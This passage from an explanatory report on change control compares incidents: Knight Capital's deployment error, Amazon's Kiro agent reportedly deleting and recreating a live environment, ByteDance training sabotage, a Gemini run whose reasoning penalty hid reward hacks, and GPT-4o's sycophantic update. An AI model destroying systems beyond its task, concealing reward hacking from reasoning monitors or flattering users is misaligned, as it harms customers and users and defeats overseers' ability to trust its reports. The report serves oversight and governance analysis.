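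Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. For a new trading scheme due to start on 1 August 2012, Knight's developers wrote new code for SMARS and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted how many shares had been bought or sold, without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on again, it would no longer register when an order was complete.

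Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check for SMARS, although other groups in the company had written procedures.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, involving more than 397 million shares. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of that trading.

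From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

The attempted rollback then made things worse. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers started running Power Peg too. A lender could make the same mistake with a model. Suppose the March model came with a new application form that asks for yearly instead of monthly income. If the night staff restored the February model but left the new form in place, every applicant would appear to earn twelve times their actual income.

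The SEC didn't say in its order whether the technician had also written the code, but even if Knight had kept its developers and deployers separate, a deployer could still have missed a server. A reviewer who read the new code before its release would also have missed the problem, because the code worked wherever it was installed. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. The equivalent check for a retrained model is to confirm after release that every server is running the approved version, which a program can do by comparing file hashes.

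Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before, but mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls. In October 2011, a trading desk had used leftover test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with fixes for that system, including a new checklist item, but didn't ask what else could send bad orders to the market. The SEC required an independent review of Knight's controls and imposed a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

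### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

A more recent case involves an AI agent, but the sources disagree about how much the agent matters. In December 2025, an interruption at AWS affected a cost-management service in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

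Amazon disputed the story. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and called the disruption extremely limited. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

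Published accounts differ on whether Amazon required review before the incident. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* states that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but that it had its operator's permissions. The Decoder reports that peer review became mandatory only after the incident. Both could be true if the two-person rule applied to the usual way Kiro pushes changes and the operator's permissions let it make them another way. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review and staff training.

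Amazon employees told the newspaper that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*. The employees were anonymous and Amazon sells both tools, so outsiders have little basis for deciding which account is right.

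Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* quotes Amazon's main defence, that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is probably right, and it means that one engineer's permissions were enough to delete a system that customers depended on. Kiro's request for authorisation wouldn't have added a second party either, since the same engineer would have granted it. The two-person rule has to apply to the account that makes the change, whatever tool the account's owner is using.

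Nobody retrained a model here, so separating training from deployment would have made no difference. The lender could still have a similar accident with a model, because rebuilding a live endpoint is a deployment even if the engineer thinks of it as a repair. If Ana asked an agent to fix a slow endpoint and the agent deleted and rebuilt it, the new endpoint would load whichever model version the configuration file named, which might not be the one Ben had approved.

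### Interference with training at ByteDance

Some changes do damage during training, before there is a model to deploy. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) also reports rumours of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance said that claims of losses on that scale and of 8,000 affected chips were seriously exaggerated. It said that the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models.

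The company then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It claimed that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and relayed by 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in October 2026, when 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compared the two sides' accounts.

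Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's training runs, but not that he did so for months. In a podcast interview described in 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he said he had stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using a script that GPT wrote. He said the other intern had been taking more than a fair share of computing power and shutting down colleagues' jobs, but that his own response was wrong.

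Former teammates published a much more serious version on the day of the interview. They allege that the interference ran from March to the end of July 2024 and used hidden code that imitated hardware faults. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives their timeline but cautions that it is one side's account and that Tian had not yet publicly responded.

By all these accounts, people in the group could affect each other's work. ByteDance says Tian used his own permissions to alter code. Tian said the other intern had administrator rights and used them to stop colleagues' programs. The former teammates say one project kept its prepared training data on a server the whole group shared. No one has claimed that a reviewer had to approve changes to a running job.

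An approval gate before deployment would not have helped, because nobody was deploying these models. The sabotage wasted computing time and work. An approver can miss this kind of sabotage because they see only the candidates that survive. If a colleague of Ana's quietly spoiled her best challenger every month, Ben would see her challengers keep losing to the champion and might conclude that the old model was hard to beat.

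Least privilege inside the training environment would address this more directly. Each account could change only its own jobs, and shared data could be read-only for everyone except its maintainer. If the former teammates are right that the code imitated hardware faults, the training platform would also need a tamper-proof log of who changed what.

### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

In Google's case, an accident changed the evidence that a reviewer would look at. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text partly to find reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for such shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

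According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but its solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of hacking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

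To estimate roughly how misleading this could be, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that the signs of hacking in the solutions track the true number.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The total number of hacks rose, and the number of hidden ones roughly quadrupled. Counting only the mentioned hacks would show an improvement of about 10 per cent, and searching the reasoning for suspicious words would suggest an even larger one.

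The penalty was the likely cause, because in a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The result still comes from only one small run, which Google states was not part of any production model.

The run produced no release candidate, so separation of duties had nothing to block. If it had produced one, the mistake would have made an honest approver who relied on the model's written reasoning more likely to accept it. The approver would have done better to examine the solutions or the training settings, where the misdirected penalty should have been visible. A second person could also have checked those settings before the run began. An early check is much better for this kind of error because, once training has finished, the model may have stopped mentioning what a reviewer needs to know.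 Google's own policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### An update that passed its review

In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published an unusually full account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

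The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During this stage of training, a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to favour those with higher scores. The score combines several signals with different weights. In simplified form,

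score = w₁ × (primary signal) + w₂ × (user rating)

Suppose an honest answer gets 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

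As part of its review process, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked it for safety, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off".

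A few experts sensed a problem with an update that had good test results. The company released it anyway and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The user trial was less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to get good ratings from users and then took users' approval as a reason to release it. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers relied on different evidence, which is probably why they noticed something that the measurements didn't show.

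Separating the right to train from the right to deploy would not have prevented this release, because other people examined the model and the company decided to go ahead. Giving the expert testers a veto might have prevented it, but they were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and might have let it through with a complaint. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

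OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night it first edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while it prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about a day. The quick prompt edit was very useful here, but a single xAI employee had altered Grok the same way two months earlier.

### The cases compared

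| Case | Who could make the change | Who could put it live | Was there a gate? | Would separating training from deployment have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee | The same employee, by xAI's account | None that held the change back | No, it was a prompt change |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone xAI did not name | Apparently the same person | Yes, but someone got around it, by xAI's account | No, it was a prompt change |
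| Knight Capital, 2012 | Software developers | One technician | No second check of the deployment | No, but a check of all eight servers could have |
| Amazon, 2025 | An engineer using Kiro | The same engineer | Accounts differ | No, but required peer review might have |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern with access to the group's work | Nobody, as the harm came during training | None reported for changes to training jobs | No, but narrower permissions might have |
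| Google, reported 2026 | Whoever set up the training run | Nobody, as the run was not for release | The run never reached one | No, and the change could have misled an approver |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's training staff | OpenAI's management, presumably | Yes, and the update passed | No, but a veto for expert testers might have |

The last column is "no" in every row, which is easy to misread because a bad change becomes an incident only if it gets past a company's controls. If Ben rejects a faulty model in March and Ana fixes it, no journalist hears about it and no regulator investigates. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account, but did not say how many candidates its reviewers had rejected. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the April update was a rare miss by a good process or a typical result of a weak one.

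Seven cases are also very few. Only one, GPT-4o, is a retrained model that reached the public, and none is a credit model. The best-known failures involve systems whose mistakes are publicly visible. Millions of people could see what Grok was writing and post screenshots of it. A lender's model rejects applicants one at a time, and someone who is wrongly rejected has no way to compare their case with others. Unreviewed retraining could be causing harm at many lenders without being reported in the news.

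Most of the accounts come from people with something to protect. xAI put the blame on an individual when it called the May change to Grok unauthorised, and Amazon protected a product it sells when it called its outage user error. ByteDance was suing Tian, who has since raised nearly $30 million for a start-up and has his own reputation to repair. OpenAI and Google deserve more trust where they admitted mistakes, though each chose what to disclose. The Knight Capital account is the most reliable of the seven because it comes from a regulator with no stake in making the company look good, but it is also the furthest from machine learning.
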